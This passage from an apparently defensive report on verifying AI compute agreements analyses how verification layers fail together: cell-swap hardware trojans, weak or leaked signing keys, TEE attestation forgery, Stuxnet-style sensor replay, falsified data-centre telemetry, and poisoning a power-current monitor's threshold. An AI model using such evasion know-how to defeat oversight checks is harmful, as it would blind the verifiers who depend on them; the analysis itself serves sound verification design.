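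The overall detection rate of 92.5% overstates detection on newer chips. Of the 40 changes, 24 (six per chip) swapped one standard cell for another. The team caught all of these on the three older chips but only three of the six on the 28-nanometre chip. At one false alarm per 3,000 cells, people would also have to check more than 300,000 false alarms by hand on a chip with a billion cells.

In 2023 the team hoped that clean rooms, better microscopes and machine learning would close the gap. Three of the original researchers worked on *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026), which reexamined the same images to find out whether the gap came from the images or the cells themselves. The new team reduced each cell to the positions of its vias, vertical connections that show up as bright dots, and combined up to 50 examples of each cell type to remove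 noise. Their software flags a cell if its dots fit another type better than the type named in the design.

| Process | Cell swaps found, 2023 method | Cell swaps found, 2026 method | False alarms, 2023 method | False alarms, 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 | over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 11 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 343 | 91 |

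The new method finds every planted swap. Dorschel and colleagues write that it reduces false alarms on three of the four chips, but their table shows a reduction on only two. The new method does badly at 65 nanometres because bright blemishes in those images look like vias. The older method is more sensitive to uneven lighting and contrast, so the two tend to go wrong for different reasons, and Dorschel and colleagues recommend using them together.

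However, both methods depend on the same images, and some swaps don't show up in them. In each of the four cell libraries (the catalogues of cells available for a manufacturing process), Dorschel and colleagues found cells that do different things but look the same or almost the same. In most of these pairs, one cell outputs the inverse of the other. The 28-nanometre library has five pairs with identical dot patterns, the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries have one each, and the closest pair at 65 nanometres is a 97% match. When the team tested swaps within the identical pairs, the older methods and the new one largely failed. Better microscopes would reduce the noise, but they can't distinguish cells whose dot patterns are identical.

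To test how much damage such a swap could do, the team altered the design of Ibex, a small open-source processor, so that every program would run with the highest privileges. This took two swapped cells at 28 nanometres and three at 65. An attacker could then bypass secure boot and read secret keys, defeating two protections that the on-chip verification layer depends on. The researchers didn't manufacture the altered processor, and they acknowledge that this simple trojan would be noticeable once a program succeeded in doing something forbidden. A trojan that stayed dormant until triggered would need significantly more swaps.

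The remedy adds little overhead, but the designer must apply it before manufacture, so it does not help chips already in data centres. Barring the nine types of cell in the five identical pairs from the 28-nanometre design added 0.013% in area, 0.047% in timing and 0.022% in power. A foundry could still insert a barred cell, but that cell would no longer look like any that belonged in the design.

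The method also works only against an attacker who swaps cells from the library, and a corrupt foundry could change the dopants instead. Some imaging methods reveal dopants, but Dorschel and colleagues expect that covering a whole die uniformly would be costly and difficult. X-ray imaging could examine chips without destroying them, but at the necessary resolution it has so far required a particle accelerator. Infrared imaging has limited resolution. The study covers only one library per generation, and nothing newer than 28 nanometres. The researchers predict that look-alike cells will become more common as features shrink, which would be a problem for leading AI chips because they use much finer processes.

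### How many chips to destroy

Because delayering destroys the chip, the Verifier can examine only a sample. Let $a$ be the share of chips that the attacker has altered, $d$ the chance that imaging catches the change in an altered chip, and $n$ the number of chips examined. If the Verifier picks at random from a large stock, the chance of at least one find is

$$P = 1 - (1 - a d)^n$$

If the attacker has altered 1% of the chips and imaging detects 90% of the altered chips it examines, each chip in the sample has a 0.9% chance of exposing the attack. With 300 chips, the chance of detecting at least one altered chip is 1 − 0.991³⁰⁰, or about 93%. The total number of chips hardly matters. A sample of 300 would work as well for the 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide (an Epoch AI count cited in *How to Catch a GPU*) as for 100,000. At an illustrative $30,000 per chip, the Verifier would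 destroy $9 million worth of hardware, not counting the cost of the microscopy.

The 93% figure assumes that misses are random, caused by something like a speck of dust over the altered cell, so that the Verifier has an independent 90% chance of catching each altered chip in the sample. But the look-alike cells suggest that if imaging can't detect a kind of change, it will miss that change on every chip. If imaging always catches 90% of the kinds of change an attacker might use and never catches the other 10%, the chance of finding an altered chip is 0.9 × (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), or about 86%, and no sample size can raise it above 90%. An attacker who knows which changes are invisible will use one of them. Then $d$ is zero, and so is $P$, however many chips the Verifier destroys. Treating repeated uses of one method as independent checks is the same mistake as multiplying the miss probabilities of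 dependent layers.

The attacker also chooses how many chips to alter. A change to the layout file affects every chip made from it, so the Verifier needs to examine only a handful, provided the change is visible. Altering fewer chips is harder to detect but takes more work, perhaps a separate production run or swapping chips at the packaging house. If only 0.1% of chips are altered, the Verifier has a 24% chance of finding one in a sample of 300, and would need to sample about 3,000 to get back to 93%.

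The source of the sample therefore matters. Suppose the attacker needs 10,000 altered chips and hides them among the world's 20.2 million. A worldwide sample of 300 would include an altered chip about one time in eight. But if all 10,000 are in a single data centre with 100,000 chips, a sample of 50 from that site would include one 99% of the time. The Verifier should draw at least part of the sample after installation, at the sites that matter most.

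Sampling is less effective for the monitoring devices, because there are fewer of them and a single compromised device may be enough for the attacker. Suppose the Verifier orders 400 taps, destroys 200 at random to image them, and installs the rest. If the attacker has altered one tap, it has a 50% chance of being among those destroyed, and imaging then has a 90% chance of catching the change. The Verifier therefore has a 45% chance of finding the altered tap, and loses half the order in the process.

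Both sides also need to trust how chips are selected for inspection. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a discussion on a forum run by the cryptocurrency research group Flashbots, outlines a procedure in which participants register every chip in a batch and then use public random numbers to choose which ones to examine. They could also register some deliberately altered chips to test whether the inspectors find them. One unsolved problem is that a half-destroyed chip may no longer be able to prove its identity, which makes it hard to tell a real finding from a fabricated accusation. The inspectors also need the chip's layout for comparison, which a company such as NVIDIA may refuse to give to a rival state.

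### Remedies and their costs

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks and countermeasures from design to manufacture and concludes that no single technique provides sufficient protection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites the survey for the view that no single check suffices against a highly capable adversary. It mentions malicious licensed blocks, dopant-level trojans and substituted dies, none of which can be patched once the chip is in use, and gives this as a reason for its own design, which needs no processor that both sides trust.

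Ilhan and colleagues recommend combining several techniques and applying the strictest checks to the chips whose corruption would do the most harm. In a verification regime, those would include the processors in the taps and the trusted cluster. But a look-alike swap with a rare trigger could escape functional tests, imaging and quite possibly side-channel tests, so using all three might still not catch it. Barring the look-alike cells would make imaging useful again.

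Using a second foundry for the taps or sensors takes extra design effort, because the circuit has to suit another factory's process and cell library, and it may reduce performance. A second foundry is hardly an option for the AI chips themselves while TSMC makes nearly all of the advanced ones. Two foundries in one country may also answer to the same government. A domestic factory is not necessarily safe either, since foreign agents can recruit or pressure its staff, as an expert told Semiconductor Engineering.

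Older and simpler processes give the buyer more factories to choose from and are usually easier to inspect, but they are slower and use more energy. This is probably acceptable for a power sensor, but a device on a single 100-gigabit network link has to process millions of packets a second, according to Cankaya and colleagues. Older processes are also not always safer. Dorschel and colleagues found more near-identical cells in the 65-nanometre library than in the newer 40-nanometre one, so a designer should compare libraries before choosing a process. Once the images are available, the analysis takes between about five hours and a little over a day on a laptop, including the manual review.

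Under overseen manufacture, inspectors or a neutral body monitor production. They would have to watch the layout file at least as closely as the factory floor, because a single employee with access to the file can swap cells without anyone else noticing. Dorschel and colleagues recommend authenticating the file when it is submitted, strictly limiting access to it and logging every change. Even one government dealing with its own suppliers needs new institutions to do this. A working group at NDIA, a US defence-industry association, looked for practical ways to trust commercial foundries with sensitive military chips and recommended a new review process.

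Records that follow each chip could help against substituted dies. SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* (2026) describes a proposal by Prabhu Jayanna of AMD to provide evidence of where a device came from, how it was built and whether anyone has altered it since. Cankaya's *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* describes another scheme, in which each chip has a permanent identifier and every company that handles the chip signs for it. But the foundry creates the first record, so a corrupt foundry could give an altered die a valid history.

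The main drawback of oversight is likely to be that it exposes manufacturing processes that foundries guard closely. Ilhan and colleagues suggest neutral verification authorities and ways of sharing data without revealing trade secrets. But if one authority certifies the parts for every layer, corrupting it could compromise them all.

Open designs address the problem of licensed blocks. Baker and colleagues call for highly vetted, open-source hardware designs for secure boot and other chip security features, which both sides could examine. Someone has to pay for the vetting, and the leading chip companies have to adopt the designs. An open design doesn't protect against changes made after the file reaches the foundry, as the altered Ibex processor illustrates, so the Verifier still has to confirm that the chip matches the published design. Baker and colleagues list this as an open problem.

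The sensor controller is the cheapest place to start, because a simple chip can realistically use a second foundry, an older process and an open design. The tap processor is harder to move if it needs an advanced process. For the AI chips, the Verifier can only oversee manufacture, restrict look-alike cells in future designs, and test samples destructively. A regime that can't afford all of this should at least make sure one layer's electronics don't come from the foundry, licensors or packaging house behind the AI chips.

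## Shared keys, components and design flaws

Two monitoring devices from different factories, both free of trojans, can still fail together if they sign their records with the same key, run the same code, or rely on the same assumption about what an attacker can do. These faults are hard to notice. A tap that stops working leaves a gap in the log, but with a stolen signing key the Prover can keep submitting records that pass every check, written to agree with one another.

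A device digitally signs a record with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The Verifier must also know that the public key belongs to a genuine device, so the manufacturer signs a certificate for that key with its own root key. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes this chain for the attestations of today's server processors. Anyone who obtains a device's private key can impersonate that device, and with the root key they could certify any number of fake devices.

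### Weak keys and leaked keys

In January 2017, Czech, Slovak and Italian researchers found that a code library from the German chipmaker Infineon generated weak keys for RSA, a widely used method of signing and encrypting. An attacker could compute the private key from the public one without physical access to the device. The researchers, led by the CRoCS research centre at Masaryk University, named the attack ROCA. The centre's announcement, *Public disclosure*, reports about 760,000 confirmed weak keys and a possible total 100 to 1,000 times as large.

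The flaw had been present since at least 2012 and went unnoticed for about five years. During that time, the affected devices were certified under two respected security schemes, FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria. Neither certification protected buyers from the flaw, so having both was no better than having one. Buyers also couldn't identify affected devices by brand, because other manufacturers had built Infineon's chips into their own products.

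The researchers found weak keys in citizens' identity documents, trusted-boot chips, software signatures, secure web connections and PGP email. A verification regime could easily use one library just as widely, to sign tap logs, protect the start-up of the trusted cluster and encrypt a whistleblower's messages. The technical and personnel layers would then share a dependency that a map of chips, cables and staff would not include.

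Giving each device its own key limits the damage from a theft, but it helps less if the library that generates the keys makes them weak. CRoCS estimated in 2017 that computing one such weak key of the common 2,048-bit length would cost $20,000 to $40,000. If 400 taps all signed with the same weak key, a Prover could forge the records of all of them for at most $40,000. If each tap had its own key from the same library, forging all the records would cost at most $16 million, which a state could still afford.

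A strong key can also be held by too many parties. Secure boot on ordinary computers and servers depends on a master key, the Platform Key, which controls the lists of approved software. American Megatrends (AMI), which writes start-up firmware for many computer makers, distributed test keys and expected each maker to replace them. Many makers shipped products with the test keys still in place, although some of the certificates were marked "DO NOT TRUST" or "DO NOT SHIP".

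In *PKfail*, the firmware security company Binarly scanned tens of thousands of firmware images from the past decade and found an untrusted key in more than 10% of them. The almost 900 models listed as affected share only 22 keys. The oldest affected firmware dates from May 2012 and the newest from June 2024. Both main processor families, x86 and ARM, were affected, so a buyer who chose one of each for diversity could have ended up with the same key in both.

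Binarly found the private half of one of these keys publicly available on GitHub, in a file with a four-character password. TechSpot's *Secure Boot rendered useless, over 200 PC models* dates the leak to late 2022 and connects the key to more than 200 models, from makers including Acer, Dell, Gigabyte, Intel and Supermicro. Binarly (2024) later found test keys from a second firmware supplier, Insyde, and reported untrusted keys in cash machines, payment terminals and voting machines.

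PKfail also shows that brand is an unreliable guide to which devices share a weakness. Dell's XPS 8960 desktop had a test key, while some other Dell product lines had replaced theirs correctly. Products from competing companies can share this weakness even when two products from the same company do not.

### When the supplier is the attacker

ROCA and PKfail appear to have been accidents, but the Swiss company Crypto AG deliberately sold rigged cipher machines. Governments relied on the company for more than five decades to protect the messages of their spies, soldiers and diplomats, according to Le News' *The Swiss company that spied on the world* (2020). Swissinfo reports that the company exploited Swiss neutrality to sell the machines to more than 100 countries, and that its owners, the CIA and German intelligence, could read the messages.

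TRT World's *Parliament says Switzerland benefitted from CIA-controlled encryption firm* (2020) reports that a Swiss parliamentary inquiry found Switzerland's own intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign services were behind the company. The Swiss service had also benefited from the arrangement. The public learned of it more than 25 years later.

A neutral supplier is therefore a weak guarantee for states that don't trust each other. A government that discovers a flaw in shared equipment may also prefer to exploit it rather than report it, so a lack of reports is poor evidence that nobody has found one. In AI verification, a Prover that could read the Verifier's messages might be able to hide a violation without forging anything, because it could learn which site the inspectors will visit next and keep the violation away from it.

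A flawed standard can do similar harm even when suppliers are honest. *Part III* of a series on hardware guarantees for AI chips (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) mentions speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately put subtle weaknesses into two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Every company that follows a weakened standard inherits the weakness, however carefully it builds its own product.

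### Two brands with the same exclusion

Confidential Computing relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that this separates the party that runs the chip (usually a cloud company) from the processor vendor that secures it and the customer that controls the data. In AI verification, the Prover would run the chip, and the Verifier would have to rely on the vendor's security.

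In autumn 2025 two academic teams showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat Intel's SGX protection on processors that use DDR4, an older memory standard. Their attacks are called WireTap and Battering RAM. A third attack, TEE.fail, works on DDR5, the newer standard that Intel's and AMD's current server processors use. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that the attack affects nearly all server products on the market with this kind of protection, and that the equipment costs less than $1,000.

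On Intel machines, the team obtained attestation keys from processors that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. They could then sign false attestations for work that had no protection. On AMD machines, they recovered only a program's signing keys from inside the protected environment, not the processor's attestation key. This would still be enough to forge results from a verification program that signs them with its own key.

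The team also got past NVIDIA's GPU attestation, without having to break the GPU, by presenting a report from a different computer as their own. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, writes that the H100's confidential mode requires a processor with Intel's, AMD's or Arm's version of the protection. NVIDIA checks the GPU's report together with evidence from the processor. If the processor's evidence is false, the Verifier can't tell whether the GPU in the report is the one that did the work, so the two pieces of evidence aren't independent even though they come from different companies.

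Both processor companies replied that they were not responsible for preventing such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) puts physical attacks outside the scope of its product and announces no plans for a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves the company's earlier position unchanged. Intel's *More Information on Encrypted Memory Frameworks* sets out that position, traces the exclusion of physical attacks to a 2021 Intel publication, and advises users to check how well the machines they trust are physically protected. Intel had therefore documented the limit four years before anyone published an attack that used it.

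The exclusion is reasonable for a cloud customer, because the cloud company guards the building and doesn't want to attack its own servers. In an AI agreement the Prover guards the building, so both vendors exclude the attacker that the Verifier worries about most.

Intel and AMD are competitors with separate designs, but this attack worked against both. They used the same memory standard and similar memory encryption, and both excluded this kind of attack from their threat models. Both also faced commercial pressure to protect more memory, which Chuang and colleagues say led to the weaker encryption in server products. The amount of protected memory rose from 512 megabytes on Intel's earlier consumer version to 1 terabyte. Reviewers can count two brands as independent layers only after checking for a shared standard, a shared threat model and a shared gap in certification.

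### Ownership certificates and new flaws in 2026

No quick repair was available. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no microcode update (a change to a processor's built-in instructions) can alter the memory encryption in current chips. Sakurai concluded in September 2026 that waiting for a robust hardware fix was not realistic that year. Baker and colleagues had already warned that insecure AI chips might need replacing before the on-chip layer could work.

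The industry has turned instead to certificates of ownership, which state that a particular processor belongs to a named organisation. If that organisation guards its buildings well, an outsider can't easily attack the machine. AMD's version is intended for cloud companies. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, set out a format for Intel's version, which covers only Intel processors. Sakurai's own system lets any organisation issue certificates for Intel, AMD and Arm processors, and each operation in the prototype took less than 10 milliseconds. (Arm hardware was not yet available, so that part of the trial used an emulator.)

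These certificates can reveal that an outsider is passing off a machine in a garage as one in a guarded data centre. A Verifier has a different problem, because the party it suspects is the Prover. Sakurai excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines, and a Prover can always reach its own. A certificate for a server in the Prover's data centre would confirm only that the server belongs to the Prover. The certificates are more useful for the trusted cluster, because both sides guard it and could both sign them.

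Seals and cameras around a server do little against an attack that needs no physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with Fabricked* reports a 2026 finding that a malicious operator could forge AMD attestation reports without such access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that software alone was enough to extract the root secret behind the attestations of AMD's EPYC Milan processors.

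Both of these findings concern AMD, so a second brand could have helped, but only if both brands checked the same work. Suppose half of a data centre's servers have Intel processors and half have AMD ones. When a flaw defeats AMD's attestation, the Prover can run the undeclared job on the AMD half, which the Intel servers' attestation doesn't cover. To benefit from having two brands, the Verifier would have to rerun samples of the AMD work on Intel machines, or check it by some method that doesn't use either company's attestation.

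### Checks for a reviewer

**Who can sign.** For each layer, a reviewer should list the device and everyone else who could produce a signature that the Verifier would accept. As Sakurai explains, the vendor knows either the attestation key or the secret behind it, so a chip company could forge a record that appears to come from one of its chips, and its government might be able to order it to do so. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, raises the possibility of such an order under US law but labels it speculative. The list should also include contractors with access to the keys, like the one behind the PKfail leak.

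A faulty signature check can accept code from someone who doesn't have the signing key. Unmitigated Risk reports that in February 2025 Google found a weakness in how AMD processors checked microcode signatures, which made it possible to load malicious microcode. The reviewer should therefore test how each device checks signatures as well as establish who holds the keys.

Comparing public keys across devices can reveal some shared keys. Binarly recognised the PKfail problem when it found the same Platform Key in devices from unrelated vendors. Public keys contain no secrets, so two rival states could collect them from every tap, sensor and server and look for duplicates.

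Devices may also share a secret for some purpose other than signing. In Secret Network, a blockchain system that relied on Intel's protection, all the computers that validated transactions held the same master key. Chuang and colleagues obtained that key by attacking just one of them. If several trusted clusters shared one decryption key, a break-in at the least guarded site would expose the evidence held at all the others.

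To find out which libraries recur across devices, a reviewer can use suppliers' lists of the code in them, but doesn't have to take those lists on trust. CRoCS discovered the ROCA flaw from statistical patterns in large numbers of keys, without taking any chip apart or reading its code. A reviewer could have every type of device generate a batch of test keys and look for unexplained patterns in them. This catches only faults that leave a pattern in the output, so it should supplement the lists rather than replace them.

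A search for shared components should include the software that checks the evidence. According to the Ritual engineer's essay, much of the blockchain industry relied on one company, Automata, to check Intel attestations, and it had deployed its checker on 11 networks. In the TEE.fail tests, a forged attestation passed that checker. Projects that relied on the checker alone were vulnerable to the same failure, but some had added their own controls, such as lists of approved participants. If two states in an AI agreement ran the same checking program, their checks would not be independent.

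**Threats that every supplier excludes.** Product documents usually state which threats the product is not meant to resist. A reviewer can compare these exclusions across suppliers, and should do the same for research proposals. For example, *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting to the properties of large AI models, assumes that the H100's hardware is trustworthy and excludes physical attacks.

| Product or proposal | What it leaves to someone else |
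|---|---|
| Intel SGX and TDX | Physical attacks on the server's memory |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Physical attacks |
| NVIDIA H100 confidential mode | Protection of the host machine, which an Intel, AMD or Arm processor must supply |
| PAL*M | Attacks on the memory connection; physical swapping of GPUs |
| TEE Anchor | Attackers who can reach the organisation's machines; hardware tampering in the supply chain |

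None of the five protects against an operator who opens its own servers. Protection against that comes from seals, cameras and inspections, and all three technical layers already rely on these. Adding another product from the table would not reduce this dependence. Aarne and Petrie suggest that such exclusions recur because commercial designers plan for less serious threats than an international agreement would face, hurry to get chips to market, and have customers who are poorly equipped to judge security.

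**Revoking a key can disable honest devices.** Once a key is compromised, the Verifier has to stop accepting it, and the disruption depends on how many honest devices use the key or share its flaw. In response to the ROCA flaw, Estonia blocked the affected national identity cards on 3 November 2017 and issued new certificates, although officials had found no sign of identity theft, according to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017). CERT-EU (2017) reports that 760,000 cards were due for an update. A Verifier that revoked the keys of every AI chip with a similar flaw would also lose the on-chip layer at all the honest sites, and might delay revocation for that reason.

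Some keys are very hard to replace. For PKfail, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, recommends firmware updates or a tool that changes the key on affected devices. But with Intel's Boot Guard, another protection for a computer's start-up, a fingerprint of the key data is fused into the hardware and cannot be changed (Binarly, 2025). If that key leaks, the machine remains vulnerable for as long as it is in use.

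Ownership certificates are better in this respect, because the organisation that issued them can withdraw one machine's certificate without waiting for the vendor or affecting the rest. They also tie each attestation to one processor's identity. A Prover that used one stolen key for 1,000 servers would submit 1,000 sets of records under one identity, and a Verifier with a register of approved processors could notice.

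Revoking keys one by one doesn't help when a bad library has made all of them weak. In the ROCA case, though, CRoCS found no weakness in the elliptic-curve keys that the same library produced, and RSA keys generated outside the device were safe to import. A tap that supports a second signature method, preferably with code from a different library, could return to service without new hardware. The designers need to include that method, and a trusted key for it, before installation. If they wait until the first key fails, the Verifier may have no reliable way to tell a genuine update from one that the Prover has forged.

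## Stuxnet and monitors that share a data path

Sensors with different makers, keys and software can still all give the Verifier false readings if their data passes through the same computer. The best-documented example is Stuxnet, malware that attacked the controllers of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz between 2007 and 2010. One version recorded normal readings and replayed them to the operators' screens and the plant's protection program while it closed valves.

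Most public knowledge of Stuxnet comes from its code, which the security company Symantec and Ralph Langner, a specialist in industrial control systems, analysed separately. Neither had access to the plant at Natanz. Langner points out in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that there is no information on how many controllers Stuxnet infected. The code is therefore strong evidence of what the attackers intended but much weaker evidence of what happened at the plant.

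### One controller behind the screens and the alarms

An enrichment centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to separate the lighter atoms, which can fuel a reactor or a bomb, from the heavier ones. At Natanz, 164 centrifuges formed a cascade of 15 stages. The centrifuges broke so often that Iran built a protection system to keep the cascades running. If a centrifuge began to vibrate, valves cut it off from the rest. Cutting off several in one stage raises the gas pressure on the others, so each stage also had an exhaust valve to relieve the pressure. According to Langner, one Siemens S7-417 controller managed the valves and pressure sensors of up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges.

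A controller like this copies its sensors' signals into memory, runs its program on those values and sends out commands. Stuxnet took over the copying in both directions, then waited for the plant to settle. *Stuxnet 0.5* (McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues), Symantec's analysis of the earliest known version, lists the conditions. Among other things, a set of valves had to stay unchanged for 300 successive readings, and at least one cascade had to have run for more than 35 days, or all of them for more than 297 days in total.

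Stuxnet then took 21 snapshots of the signals, one second apart, and replayed them in a loop. The legitimate program kept running on false inputs, and its commands no longer reached the valves. The operators' screens and any software alarms drew on the same memory, so they would have indicated normal operation too. Meanwhile, Stuxnet closed the valves at both ends of the cascade, so that gas could flow in but not out. The screens, the alarms and the protection program all depended on one copy of the readings, so they were not three independent safeguards.

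The exhaust valves, which should have relieved the pressure, were harder to defeat because each stage had its own small pressure controller. But these controllers accepted settings from the main one, and Langner believes Stuxnet used this to change the sensors' calibration so that any pressure registered as normal. He labels this step an assumption. He also thinks Iran probably used a version of the S7-417 with a backup controller. A backup helps if the first controller breaks, but not if both run the same malicious code.

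The replay is well established as a feature of the code. The Langner Group's *Matching Langner's Stuxnet analysis and Symantec's dossier update* (2011) states that Langner published the finding in November 2010 and that Symantec confirmed it the following February. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* describes the same 21-second recording, but in a later version of Stuxnet whose valve attack was unfinished and never ran. McDonald and colleagues then analysed a working version submitted to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007. They say it is unclear whether that version succeeded.

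### The speed attack and what stayed outside it

In 2009 the attackers turned to the speed of the rotors, which a separate set of smaller controllers managed. Stuxnet sent commands to raise the speed from the normal 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for 15 minutes. About a month later, it sent commands to slow the rotors to 120 and speed them up again, over 50 minutes.

The two analyses disagree about how Stuxnet would have hidden the attack from the operators. Symantec reports that Stuxnet recorded the normal motor frequencies and played them back to WinCC, Siemens' monitoring software. Langner denies that this attack used replay and says it suspended the controller's normal program, so the memory kept the last values from before the attack. Either method would leave a normal speed on the screen if Natanz displayed speeds through WinCC, which Langner could not confirm.

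Some evidence of the attack did not depend on the falsified readings. The protection system ran on other controllers, and the speed attack did not target it, so Langner expects that it isolated centrifuges as they broke. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, left open whether independent safety systems had saved some of the machines. Symantec told them it had found no code that would stop the plant from emptying the gas out of its centrifuges. Langner also argues that experienced staff could have heard 164 centrifuges slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection.

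Checking the controller's program would have been less useful, because engineers usually did this through an infected computer. They program these controllers from an ordinary Windows machine called an engineering workstation. Symantec found that when someone used an infected workstation to read the main program's altered blocks, Stuxnet supplied clean copies. It also left its own blocks out of any listing. A Verifier who inspects a monitoring device through the Prover's laptop could be deceived in the same way.

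In the TRITON case of 2017, attackers could also reach the plant's dedicated safety controllers through a connected engineering workstation. Langner had warned four years earlier that protection systems often run on the same hardware as ordinary controllers, and that nobody had designed the protection systems' redundancy to withstand a cyberattack. A map of what the verification layers share should therefore include every computer that can reprogram a monitoring device, even one that technicians connect only for maintenance.

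### What the inspectors could see

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had its own cameras on every entrance at Natanz, and inspectors later looked at each item the cameras had recorded. Warrick's *Iran Nuclear Facility Recovers From Cyberattack* cites two European diplomats with access to the agency's files, who said Iran removed 900 to 1,000 broken centrifuges over a few months, far more than usual. The Federation of American Scientists' *Increased Safeguards at Natanz* explains that the camera cases reveal tampering and that inspectors download the images themselves. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the images passed through the plant's controllers, so false pressure or speed readings could not have hidden the removals.

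The cause was much harder to establish. Warrick reports that inspectors examined the machines but could not tell why they had failed. Iranian officials said they were replacing centrifuges that had stood idle for months and needed refurbishing. Albright and colleagues considered a bad batch of parts another possible cause, and officials close to the IAEA told them that as many as 10% of these centrifuges could fail in an ordinary year. The agency did not know which controllers or motor drives the plant used. In October 2010 Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, was still blaming the centrifuge design and a shortage of components, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Heinonen in Haaretz* (2010).

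A month later, Iran's president admitted that hostile software had caused problems for a limited number of centrifuges. Stuxnet is a likely cause of the unusual losses in late 2009 and early 2010, but the removals don't prove it. Langner accepts that the problems could in theory have had a completely different cause.

The IAEA's figures were also coarse. Its report *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2010) gives 3,772 centrifuges receiving gas in late January 2010. That is exactly 23 cascades of 164 machines, so the agency seems to have counted whole cascades. If the protection system had isolated a dozen centrifuges in a working cascade, the count would not have changed.

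The agency had better evidence for its main task, making sure that Iran was not secretly enriching or diverting uranium. It took environmental samples and had made 35 unannounced inspections at the plant since March 2007. It also independently calibrated the operator's scales and used them to compare the uranium gas that went in with what came out. Over about ten weeks, 2,516 kilograms went in and 2,257 came out. The IAEA attributed the missing 259 kilograms, about 10% of the input, mainly to gas still held in the equipment. Arms Control Wonk (2008) observed that to cheat at Natanz without detection, Iran would have had to fool the cameras and gamble on the timing of random inspections.

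Cameras are less independent if the Prover keeps the recordings. In a later dispute, Iran refused to hand over the memory cards from IAEA cameras. Without them, the agency could not confirm whether Iran had begun producing centrifuge parts at Esfahan, according to Crisis Group. At another site, in Karaj, the agency found cameras damaged and destroyed after Iran had removed them, as Karimi and Debre reported in *Iran's nuclear chief admits removal of damaged IAEA cameras*. In both cases the IAEA knew that it was missing evidence, whereas a replayed reading gives no sign that anything is missing.

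### When the data centre's management system lies

The operators at Natanz were the victims of Stuxnet, but in an AI agreement the Prover operates the data centre and may be the deceiver, so it needs no stolen passwords or infected laptops to gain access. If chip telemetry (the chips' own reports of their activity, power and temperature), rack power readings and cooling data all pass through one management system, the Prover can change all three there.

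Suppose a site uses 100 megawatts, of which 20 go to an undeclared training job on chips that the Prover reports as idle. The management system marks those chips as idle and subtracts 20 megawatts from the rack readings. Cooling data might seem to offer a check, because nearly all the electricity ends up as heat. In a water-cooled site, the power is roughly

$$P \approx \dot{m}\, c\, (T_{\text{out}} - T_{\text{in}})$$

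where $\dot{m}$ is the mass of water flowing per second, $c$ is the heat needed to warm a kilogram of water by one degree, and the bracket is how much the water warms up on its way through. If 100 megawatts warm the water by 10 degrees, 80 megawatts would warm the same flow by 8. The management system therefore reports a return temperature two degrees too low, and the three sets of readings agree. Since this one system can falsify all of them, it forms a minimal cut set by itself, and comparing the readings with one another adds nothing.

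| Reading | How it reaches the Verifier | Does it survive a lying management system? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip telemetry | Through the management system | No, unless the chip signs it and the key is sound |
| Rack power meters | Through the management system | No, unless each meter signs its own readings |
| Coolant flow and temperature | Through the management system | No, unless each sensor signs its own readings |
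| Verifier's probe on a chip's power supply | By the Verifier's own cable | Yes, for the chips it covers |
| Utility's meter outside the site | From the utility | Yes, but only as a total |
| Inspector's portable instruments | By hand | Yes, for the time of the visit |

In this example, the utility's meter reveals the false report because it shows 100 megawatts where the site reports 80. The meter would not help if the Prover declared a 20-megawatt job answering users' requests but used those chips to train a forbidden model, because the power and cooling totals would all be true. To detect that substitution, the Verifier needs evidence of what the chips are computing.

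### Sensors the Prover's system never handles

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a sensor that could provide such evidence. He clamped a current probe to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 chip and assumed that the operator controlled the chip's software but couldn't touch the probe. He fitted a statistical model to the current recorded while the chip was idle or running a language model for users, and the monitor flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, even when the operator used one of five methods to disguise it. On the test day, the monitor detected all 188 complete episodes of training hidden among declared work, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

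These results are strong, but they cover only one chip and a small model, and the operator did not adapt to the detector. Kimpson's probe also measures only rapid changes in current, so its readings would not add up to a total that the Verifier could compare with the utility's meter. That comparison would need other sensors.

The Prover may still be able to corrupt what the monitor learns. Kimpson set the alarm threshold using 340 windows of declared work. When he added 18 windows (90 seconds) of training, the monitor stopped detecting one form of hidden training altogether. It raised no extra alarms on declared work, so the Verifier would have had no sign of trouble. The Verifier could run a job known to be training and check whether the monitor flags it. This test exposed a different fault, in which the monitor had never learned what an idle chip looked like. But the test missed the corrupted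 threshold, because the monitor still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training.

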